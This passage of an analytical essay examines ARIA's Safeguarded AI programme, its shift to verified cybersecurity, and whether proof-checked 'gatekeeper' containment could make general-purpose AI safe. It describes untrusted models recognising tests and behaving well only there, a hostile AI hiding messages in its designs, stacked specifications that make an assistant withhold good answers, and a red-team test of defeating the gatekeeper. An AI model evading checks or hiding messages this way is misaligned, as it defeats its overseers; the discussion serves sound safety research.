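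The eight projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, according to ARIA. In its call, ARIA had envisaged three to six blue teams. Each project receives an average of £2.75 million, more than four times the average for a Phase 1 pilot. ARIA has kept the call open for more blue teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) gave the next cut-off as 31 October 2026.

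The cybersecurity teams must also publish their specifications and proofs. Phase 1 teams could keep an operator's information inside the programme, which helped them win the operator's trust but left outsiders with little to check.

### How the thesis changed

| | Plan of 2024 | Plan of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Show that gatekeepers are a practical way to deploy powerful AI | Make critical systems more resilient as AI spreads |
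| First applications | Cyber-physical systems | Security-critical software |
| Value of a suitable application | Billions of pounds at full deployment | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year in mature use |
| Source of AI skills | A specialist team with £18 million | Whatever models are available |
| Main test | An operator uses the system every day | The component survives attack and has a credible route to adoption |

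The old and new figures for value measure different things, so the drop in ambition may be smaller than it looks. In an earlier call for the machine-learning strand, ARIA (2025) still described applications worth "billions of pounds", without giving a period. A system that saves £300 million a year would save £3 billion in ten years, so it might meet both standards. The new wording does, however, make it easier for a smaller domain to qualify.

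ARIA claims a much larger value for cybersecurity. It takes a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020 and extends the trend to £10 trillion in 2025. It attributes 30 to 40% of that, or £3 trillion to £4 trillion a year, to pure cyber, and concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least £1 trillion annually. That figure is for solving the whole problem worldwide, so it gives little indication of what eight verified components would save.

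The treatment of verified software changed more clearly. ARIA left it out in 2024 because AI researchers already accepted its value, but now puts it first. Ammann says this is because formal methods have yet to prove useful in practice, at scale, across the software that industry depends on. That fits the earlier view, since researchers can accept that a method works while companies find it too expensive. But the new demonstrations address a different sceptic. A verified SSH server might persuade a software company that proofs have become affordable, but it would do little to persuade someone who doubts that anyone can write a trustworthy world model of a hospital.

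### What remains for cyber-physical work

ARIA let all the Phase 1 projects continue to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a small number of teams that had made exceptional progress. In October 2026, ARIA's programme page still described these extensions as under consideration, so there is no public confirmation that any team received one. The late end date of the Birmingham and AstraZeneca project and HASH's pilots in mid-2026 are consistent with extensions, but don't prove that either team received one.

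The 2026 thesis keeps most of the original domains on a list of possible applications, including energy dispatch, telecoms networks, drug supply chains, clinical trials and bioreactors. Ammann plans to move towards such systems as the tools improve, first taking on distributed software, hardware and embedded devices (the small computers inside machines). The tooling strand is still working on models that combine continuous physics, random events and neural networks, all of which a bioreactor needs but a firewall largely does not.

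Ammann leaves open whether to hold another applications call in 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year, so a team that started in April would have nine months, less than the 12 to 15 months that ARIA gave the pilots just to prepare.

### Should ARIA have finished a demonstration?

Rapid progress in AI was a good reason to cancel the machine-learning strand, but it would also have made Phase 2 easier, because teams that had written their specifications by hand in 2025 could have used much better AI assistants in 2026. ARIA's first reason therefore supports changing the tools for Phase 2 more than cancelling the round.

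The second reason is also only partly convincing. Open access to dangerous models weakens the case for a deployment API as protection against misuse, but a grid operator would still want to know whether a controller will overload a line. Ammann also warns that society may fail to adopt beneficial AI because people don't trust it, which was the original argument for the applied strand.

The practical case for stopping is stronger than either of the reasons ARIA gave. The Phase 2 teams were going to use the gatekeeper workflow, and ARIA had just cancelled the strand that would have supplied much of its AI. No pilot team appears to have published a proof certificate for a working controller. If Phase 2 had started in mid-2026, the teams would have had about 18 months to assemble the missing tools, model a real operation and persuade an operator to rely on the result, and they might well have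 produced only a second set of pilots.

There is also a fair case for putting cybersecurity first. A proof about a battery controller applies only if the computer is running the controller that the company checked, so an attacker who replaces the software makes the proof irrelevant. The threat is also immediate. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

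However, urgent problems attract other funders. Two days later, the British government announced £130 million for projects to protect critical infrastructure and the wider economy from cyberattacks, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Those projects may not involve formal proofs, so ARIA's work could still add something new. But provably safe control of a drug factory probably had fewer other possible funders. Success in cybersecurity is also uncertain. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that more advanced AI could remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verified software.

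On balance, ARIA had good reason to prioritise cybersecurity but less reason to drop every planned demonstration. One Phase 2 team would have cost about as much as one of the new cybersecurity projects. A narrow problem such as putting mobile network cells to sleep would have been a sensible choice, because the backup is simple and a mistake rarely endangers anyone. Even a modest trial could have shown whether an operator would act on a proof that depends on a model of its customers.

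## What a bounded demonstration can show about general-purpose AI

If ARIA had funded a year-long trial in which a mobile operator used a controller with a proof certificate to put cells to sleep, and the operator had saved energy with few overloads, other operators would have had good reason to try such a controller. But the programme also had the larger aim of finding a safer way to use AI systems that can attempt almost any task. Putting cells to sleep is a bounded problem, with a known set of variables, actions and ways to fail, so a successful trial would still be several steps short of that aim.

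### What ARIA proposed to check

ARIA planned to use general-purpose models to build systems for particular jobs and to check each system before anyone deployed it. It never proposed to prove a chatbot safe. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers keep in a containment vessel while they draw power from it. The AI works inside a sealed software container, where it writes a program or trains a small neural network and proves that the product meets the specification, and only the product leaves the container.

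A proof about a battery controller doesn't depend on whether the general-purpose model that designed it is trustworthy. It therefore avoids a weakness of testing the model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a model might recognise the test environment and behave well only there.

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted to show that the gatekeeper could be a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable applications, although each individual proof would be narrow. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, said a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety" (ARIA, 2024).

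### Five claims that need different evidence

A successful demonstration might lead people to make any of these claims, each more ambitious than the one before:

1. The guarantee holds in one domain.
2. The system beats the baseline in that domain.
3. Frontier AI made the difference.
4. The tools transfer to new domains at falling cost.
5. The approach makes general-purpose AI safe to use.

To establish that the guarantee holds, engineers need a certificate that the proof checker accepts, and they must confirm that the controller in service is the one they checked. Independent experts also have to audit the world model and compare it with what happens on the network. In the cell-sleep example, the limit is an average of 2.2 overloads per cell a year. If a cell had eight in a year, the world model would probably be wrong, because independent overloads at that rate would total eight or more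 only about 0.2% of the time. Two overloads would be consistent with the limit but wouldn't confirm it, since the year might not have included the worst conditions.

A controller that kept every cell awake would satisfy the same guarantee but save no energy. To show that a system improves on the operator's current method, evaluators have to test it against a well-tuned version of that method, with the same traffic and the same limit on overloads. They should compare results in bad weeks as well as ordinary ones.

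Even a large improvement over the baseline may owe little to frontier AI. The engineers may have written down an accurate model of the traffic for the first time, after which any decent optimiser could have found the savings. The GradMAP agents on Oxford's simulated grid, for example, learned without a frontier model. Testing frontier AI's contribution requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what difference it makes. One team would work with frontier AI, and another would have the same data, software and time but work without it. Since the AI might help to write the world model, find the proof or design the controller, evaluators would ideally remove it from each task separately.

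General-purpose models can do some demanding technical work. Ammann cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. But the original toolkit defined what the new one had to do, and whoever writes the first world model of a drug factory has no original to copy.

Frontier AI might also make a large difference on one network only because specialists spent two years adapting it to that network. To show that the tools transfer, teams would have to use them in domains with different mathematics and report all the resources required each time. Ammann distinguishes scope (the kinds of system people can model and verify) from scale (how close the verified products get to real use). Applying the tools to a bioreactor would extend the scope, which is a harder test of transfer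 than extending the scale by rolling the sleep controller out across a whole country.

An estimate of the resources needed has to include people's time as well as computing. Suppose the first system takes 10,000 hours of expert work, with 3,000 for the world model, 5,000 for the proof and 2,000 for auditing the model and specification. If AI halves the modelling time and cuts the proof time by 90%, the total drops to 4,000 hours, half of which is auditing. Even a perfect proof-finding AI could then save only another 500 hours. Auditing may also take a lot of work at full scale. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists using AI to audit formal versions of what science knows about the Earth.

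Even if a demonstration's methods could be transferred to every grid and factory with little extra work, they would not cover most uses of general-purpose AI. Dalrymple estimates that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify so precisely that each has a unique solution. He wants unique solutions because a hostile AI could otherwise hide something in its work. For example, if engineers ask for a mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency, many designs will qualify, and the AI could choose one with a hidden message in its surface. Dalrymple would add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until the AI could prove that only one design was best, so that it could supply only that design or none at all.

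An ordinary certificate for a battery controller doesn't meet this standard. Many controllers keep the voltage within limits, and some of them could leak a household's data through their charging pattern without violating a proof about voltage. To show that the approach makes general-purpose AI safe to use, ARIA would also need evidence that the container keeps the AI confined, that people can get most of what they want from checked products, and that they don't use an unrestricted model for the rest.

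A safety case could combine these different kinds of evidence. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by researchers at the University of York, takes a whole-system approach that covers both narrow AI and general-purpose models. A proof certificate for a grid would be only a small part of a general-purpose model's safety case.

### From small proofs to large systems

ARIA's criteria favoured domains with settled science and reasonable predictability, so any success would come from one of the easier domains. Three successes in domains that met all seven criteria would be little evidence that the approach would work in a domain that failed several of them.

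Dalrymple replies that many well-defined problems happen to lie in critical infrastructure, such as supply chains, aerospace, drug manufacturing and power grids, where reliability matters most. He calls this coincidence "spookily fortunate". This is a good answer if the aim is to make infrastructure more resilient, but it is less helpful for a general-purpose assistant, because its users bring problems that nobody has selected to suit the method.

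Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, raises a related difficulty. He accepts that engineers can prove that one cloud customer's software can't break out and affect another's, but he struggles to see how a collection of such proofs would protect society. Dalrymple answers with the example of an AI-managed factory that makes protective masks. The proof only has to show that the robots make masks and nothing else, such as drones. It doesn't have to show that the masks would stop an epidemic. Dalrymple argues that enough of these factories would leave people better protected against engineered diseases. That seems sensible, although a proof about one factory doesn't prevent someone from making drones in another.

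Within a single large system, engineers can combine small proofs through assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof for each part assumes that its neighbours stay within certain limits, and separate proofs show that they do. Suppose two neighbouring districts have voltage errors of $x$ and $y$ per cent, and each has a controller that halves its own error every minute:

$$x_{t+1}=\tfrac12x_t+c\,y_t+w_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=\tfrac12y_t+c\,x_t+v_t$$

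The number $c$, which is zero or positive, measures how strongly the districts affect each other, and the disturbances $w_t$ and $v_t$ are at most 0.1 in either direction. If the districts are unconnected, $c$ is zero and an error that starts within 0.2% stays there. If $c$ is ¼, both errors can stay within 0.4%, because

$$\tfrac12\times0.4+\tfrac14\times0.4+0.1=0.4$$

Each district's guarantee relies on the other's, but the argument isn't circular because each step uses only the errors from a minute before. If $c$ is ½, however, the two controllers are unsafe together even though each is safe alone, because the worst disturbances can increase both errors by 0.1 points every minute without limit.

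The works that Ammann lists as informing the programme include a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on this kind of reasoning. It concerns Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles into a stable state. Such methods could let a team reuse the proof for one district in a model of a whole city. But a trial in a single district would not test that reuse, because its world model would treat the rest of the city as a fixed set of outside disturbances.

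### Could ordinary control do the same job?

Long before frontier AI existed, control engineers were proving that simple controllers are safe, and the bioreactor's temperature certificate took only a few lines of algebra. If a classical controller provides the same guarantee and performance for the same cost, the demonstration is useful to the operator but is not evidence in favour of frontier AI.

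Dalrymple argues for using frontier AI because he expects the best solutions to large problems, and the proofs that they work, to be too complicated for people to follow. He argues that good scientific theories tend to be simple, but good engineering designs, such as graphics processors, can have billions of components. Ammann likewise suggests that for a large grid with neural controllers, AI might learn a certificate that nobody could write by hand.

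Frontier AI could also help build a controller that contains no AI. A language model might write the equations, choose a classical method and find the proof, leaving the operator with a short conventional program. A fair comparison therefore has to include the work of building the controller as well as its performance.

AI can also speed up difficult calculations without anyone having to trust it. Dalrymple gives the example of a partial differential equation, which can describe how a fluid, for instance, changes across space and time. Solving one may be very hard, but if a neural network proposes a solution, software can substitute it into the equation and measure the error. The assumptions behind the proof remain equations that people can read. This would help most where the equations are known but slow to solve, and rather less where nobody agrees on them.

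### People and attackers in the world model

Labenz also says he doesn't know how to become confident in a world model, so relying on one seems to move his uncertainty elsewhere. Dalrymple replies that scientists have had centuries of success with short, simple laws that also hold in new situations. He thinks known physics is accurate enough for anything on the scale of human infrastructure.

He adds that a world model doesn't have to forecast everything. Nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead, but someone might still prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. A simpler example is that a battery holding 10 kWh can't release 11 kWh, whatever its controller does.

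The history of bridges provides some support. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too. Engineers achieved this without a model of everything that can happen to a bridge.

Physical laws don't cover human behaviour, and deliberate attackers are especially hard to model. Suppose a region has a million car chargers that draw 7 kW each. If their owners act independently, the chance that 100,000 chargers will switch on in the same second is negligible, so a modeller may leave that case out. But an attacker who takes over 10% of the chargers can switch them all on at once, adding 700 MW of demand.

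Dalrymple and colleagues advise allowing too much rather than too little in a world model. A modeller following this advice could let any 100,000 chargers switch on together, so that the guarantee would cover this attack. But the grid company would then need 700 MW of fast backup, and the proof would fail if the attacker controlled 20% of the chargers. A world model that allows for the attack and one that doesn't could perform equally well in a trial without an attacker.

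### Tasks without an agreed specification

If someone asks an AI assistant to help settle a family dispute over an inheritance, reasonable people will disagree about which outcomes are unacceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, it is hard to specify a task in an open-ended domain without leaving a substantial gap between what people specify and what they intend.

One proposal is to use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over possible specifications, some of which an AI system might learn. This reduces the risk that one badly worded rule will let something harmful through, but it also makes the system more cautious. If each of three specifications wrongly rejects 10% of good answers, and these errors are independent, an assistant that must satisfy all three will withhold about 27% of its good answers.

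People can also define harm separately for each use. That works well for a voltage limit and fairly well for a dose rule, but the method then again covers only bounded problems. Stating what people want is difficult even in software. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by Lahiri whose title calls formalising intent a "grand challenge" for reliable AI coding.

Dalrymple now limits his claim to narrow applications. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he thinks developers could build safety cases for those in which people can reliably audit the definition of a safety hazard. A grid or a drug factory might meet that condition, but the inheritance dispute doesn't, however many grid trials succeed.

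### Why rival developers might agree

Dalrymple hoped that demonstrations would also affect the race between AI developers. In his plan, developers would use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until those systems had built enough defences against rogue AI to make unrestricted AI agents safe to release. He argued that rivals might agree to this if it took less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way.

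Appendix B of the thesis, as ARIA (2024) published it, presents the choice as a game between two developers. Each chooses a safe design or a mainstream one. Winning the race with a mainstream design and no accident is worth 1, and an accident leaves both developers with 0. The game needs several other numbers, and a grid or clinical trial demonstration could shed light on only a few of them:

| Assumption | Value | Could a demonstration test it? |
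|---|---|---|
| Risk of an accident with a mainstream design | 50% | No |
| Risk of an accident with a safe design | 0.6% | Only for the system in the trial |
| Chance that a safe developer beats a mainstream rival | 5% | No |
| Value left for the loser if a mainstream winner has no accident | 10% of the winner's value | No |
| Value left for the loser if the winner's design is safe | At least 99% of the winner's value | No, because it depends on an agreement to share |
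| Yearly rate at which developers discount future income | 5.33% | No |
| Years before unrestricted AI is safe to release, $T$ | 10 | Partly, by showing how long one system takes |
| Share of mainstream value that safe designs earn until then, $\alpha_0$ | 16.9% | Partly, by measuring value in one domain |

The last three numbers determine $\alpha$, the value of a safe design as a share of a mainstream one's:

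$$\alpha=\alpha_0(1-\gamma^T)+\gamma^T,\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{1.0533}$$

With these values, the first ten years account for about 40% of all future income after discounting. The safe developer earns 16.9% of the mainstream amount during that period and all of it afterwards, so $\alpha$ is about 0.66. The expected payoffs to a developer are then:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
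|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Developer chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Most of the 0.51 comes from winning. A mainstream developer beats a safe rival 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, which leaves $0.95\times0.5=0.475$. The safe rival wins the other 5% of the time and shares the benefits, which adds about 0.03.

The developer does better by matching its rival's choice. If the rival chooses safe, the developer's payoff is 0.66 with safe and 0.51 with mainstream; if the rival chooses mainstream, it is 0.08 with safe and 0.28 with mainstream. This is a stag hunt, a game with two Nash equilibria, or outcomes in which neither player gains by changing course alone. In one, both choose safe, as Dalrymple prefers, and in the other, both choose mainstream and the race continues. With these payoffs, a developer should choose the safe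 design only if it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same.

The thesis's rule of thumb is slightly generous for this model. If safe designs earned nothing during the wait, both developers choosing safe would still be an equilibrium for waits of up to about 13 years. Earning 5% would extend this limit to only about 14 years, and a 15-year wait would require earnings of about 8.6%. A demonstration that shortened the expected wait by two years would therefore help more than one that raised expected earnings from zero to 5%.

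The accident risk matters even more. Dalrymple chose 50% as the least confident estimate, but if developers think the risk is 5%, $\alpha$ has to be above 0.96. Over a ten-year wait, safe designs would then have to earn about 90% of what mainstream AI earns. With the values in the table, cooperation is an equilibrium only if developers believe the mainstream risk is above about 34%. Developers who discount the future at only 1% a year would need to believe it is above about 9%. Making a grid safer doesn't show how high the mainstream risk is.

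*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common view that each developer prefers to build powerful AI whatever its rival does. Dalrymple's model gives a stag hunt when the accident risk is 50%. If the risk is 5% and the table's other values stay the same, it gives a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer prefers the mainstream design whatever the other does, even though both would gain if both chose the safe design.

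Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model another reason to race in a working paper described by UChicago Harris (2026). In their model, firms may keep racing even when the expected value of achieving artificial general intelligence is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Dalrymple's game doesn't include the option of staying out.

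His game also leaves out the companies that adapt AI for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) treats these domain specialists and the creators of general-purpose AI as separate players. The distinction matters because a successful grid trial might persuade a specialist that certified controllers are profitable, even if the company that trained the underlying model still earns more from unrestricted access.

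Success in one market would therefore be a weak basis for a worldwide agreement, but it could still help settle how long the method takes to develop. Dalrymple says that in 2022 he estimated 5 to 10 years, while Connor Leahy, another AI safety advocate, expected 30 to 60. In the thesis, Dalrymple says people generally expect a 30-year wait with 3% of mainstream earnings, and under those assumptions both developers would rather race than cooperate. He hoped a successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%, which is just enough to make safe the better choice for a developer whose rival also chooses it. Choosing safe is then worth 0.53, compared with 0.50 for choosing mainstream.

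Dalrymple no longer expects such an agreement. He told The Cognitive Revolution that coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but that perceived risk has been falling since about 2024. He also thinks China's effort to make its own advanced chips has removed the incentive for a joint slowdown. Ammann hopes, more modestly, that working systems will gradually change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe is possible. A single good demonstration could contribute to that without changing any developer's strategy.

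### A test that could separate the claims

A stronger test would use the same modelling language, AI assistants and proof checker in two unlike domains, such as controlling voltage on local grids and ordering medicines for hospitals. Voltage control involves continuous physics, and its results appear within minutes. Medicine orders depend on people's demand, and a mistake may not show up for weeks.

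Before work began, the evaluators would publish the safety limits, the baseline for each domain and the smallest improvement that would count as success, perhaps a 3% reduction in cost. The operators' own engineers should tune the baselines. Each comparison would then address a different question:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Certified system against the operator's best conventional method | Does the system beat the baseline? |
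| Same tools with and without frontier AI | Did frontier AI make the difference? |
| Certified system against an ordinary machine-learning controller, in simulation | What does the guarantee cost in performance? |
| New domain with and without tools and models from the other domain | Does earlier work make the next system cheaper? |

The teams would record every hour of expert work, including audits and abandoned models. Suppose the medicine system takes one team 8,000 hours from scratch and another team 5,000 hours with tools inherited from the grid work. The tools would have saved 3,000 hours, provided that the two teams were equally skilled and neither had worked on the grid. Repeating the comparison from medicines to the grid would show whether the saving depends on the order. All teams should also use the same version of the frontier model throughout. Otherwise, the later system might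 take fewer hours only because AI had improved.

This would be expensive, because running teams with and without frontier AI in both domains would take four teams even before any tools passed between them. That is as many teams as ARIA planned to fund in all of Phase 2.

The systems that passed simulation would run for a year, with a backup ready to take over. On the grid, the evaluators could randomly assign each week to the certified controller or the baseline. If weekly costs vary by about 10% for other reasons, detecting a 3% saving with the usual statistical standards would take about 350 weeks of data. Ten local networks could supply that much data in 35 weeks if their results were independent, but a full year would also cover summer sunshine and winter heating.

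Even a year without violations wouldn't confirm a very small risk. The certified controller would be in charge for about 1,825 network-days, which could support a daily risk limit of about 0.16% but not one of 0.01%. The evaluators would learn more by recording how often real conditions fell outside the world model and how often the backup took over. At the end of the year, the operator's choice to pay to keep the system or switch it off would show whether it valued the guarantee enough to use it.

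The evaluators should also test the gatekeeper against an AI system trying to defeat it. In simulation, they could ask a separate frontier model to design a controller that passes every check but still damages equipment or leaks customers' data. If it succeeds, the specification or the world model is too weak, even if the honest teams' controllers worked perfectly. Failure after many attempts would be some evidence that people can safely use an untrusted general-purpose model's work in these two domains, although a more capable model might succeed.
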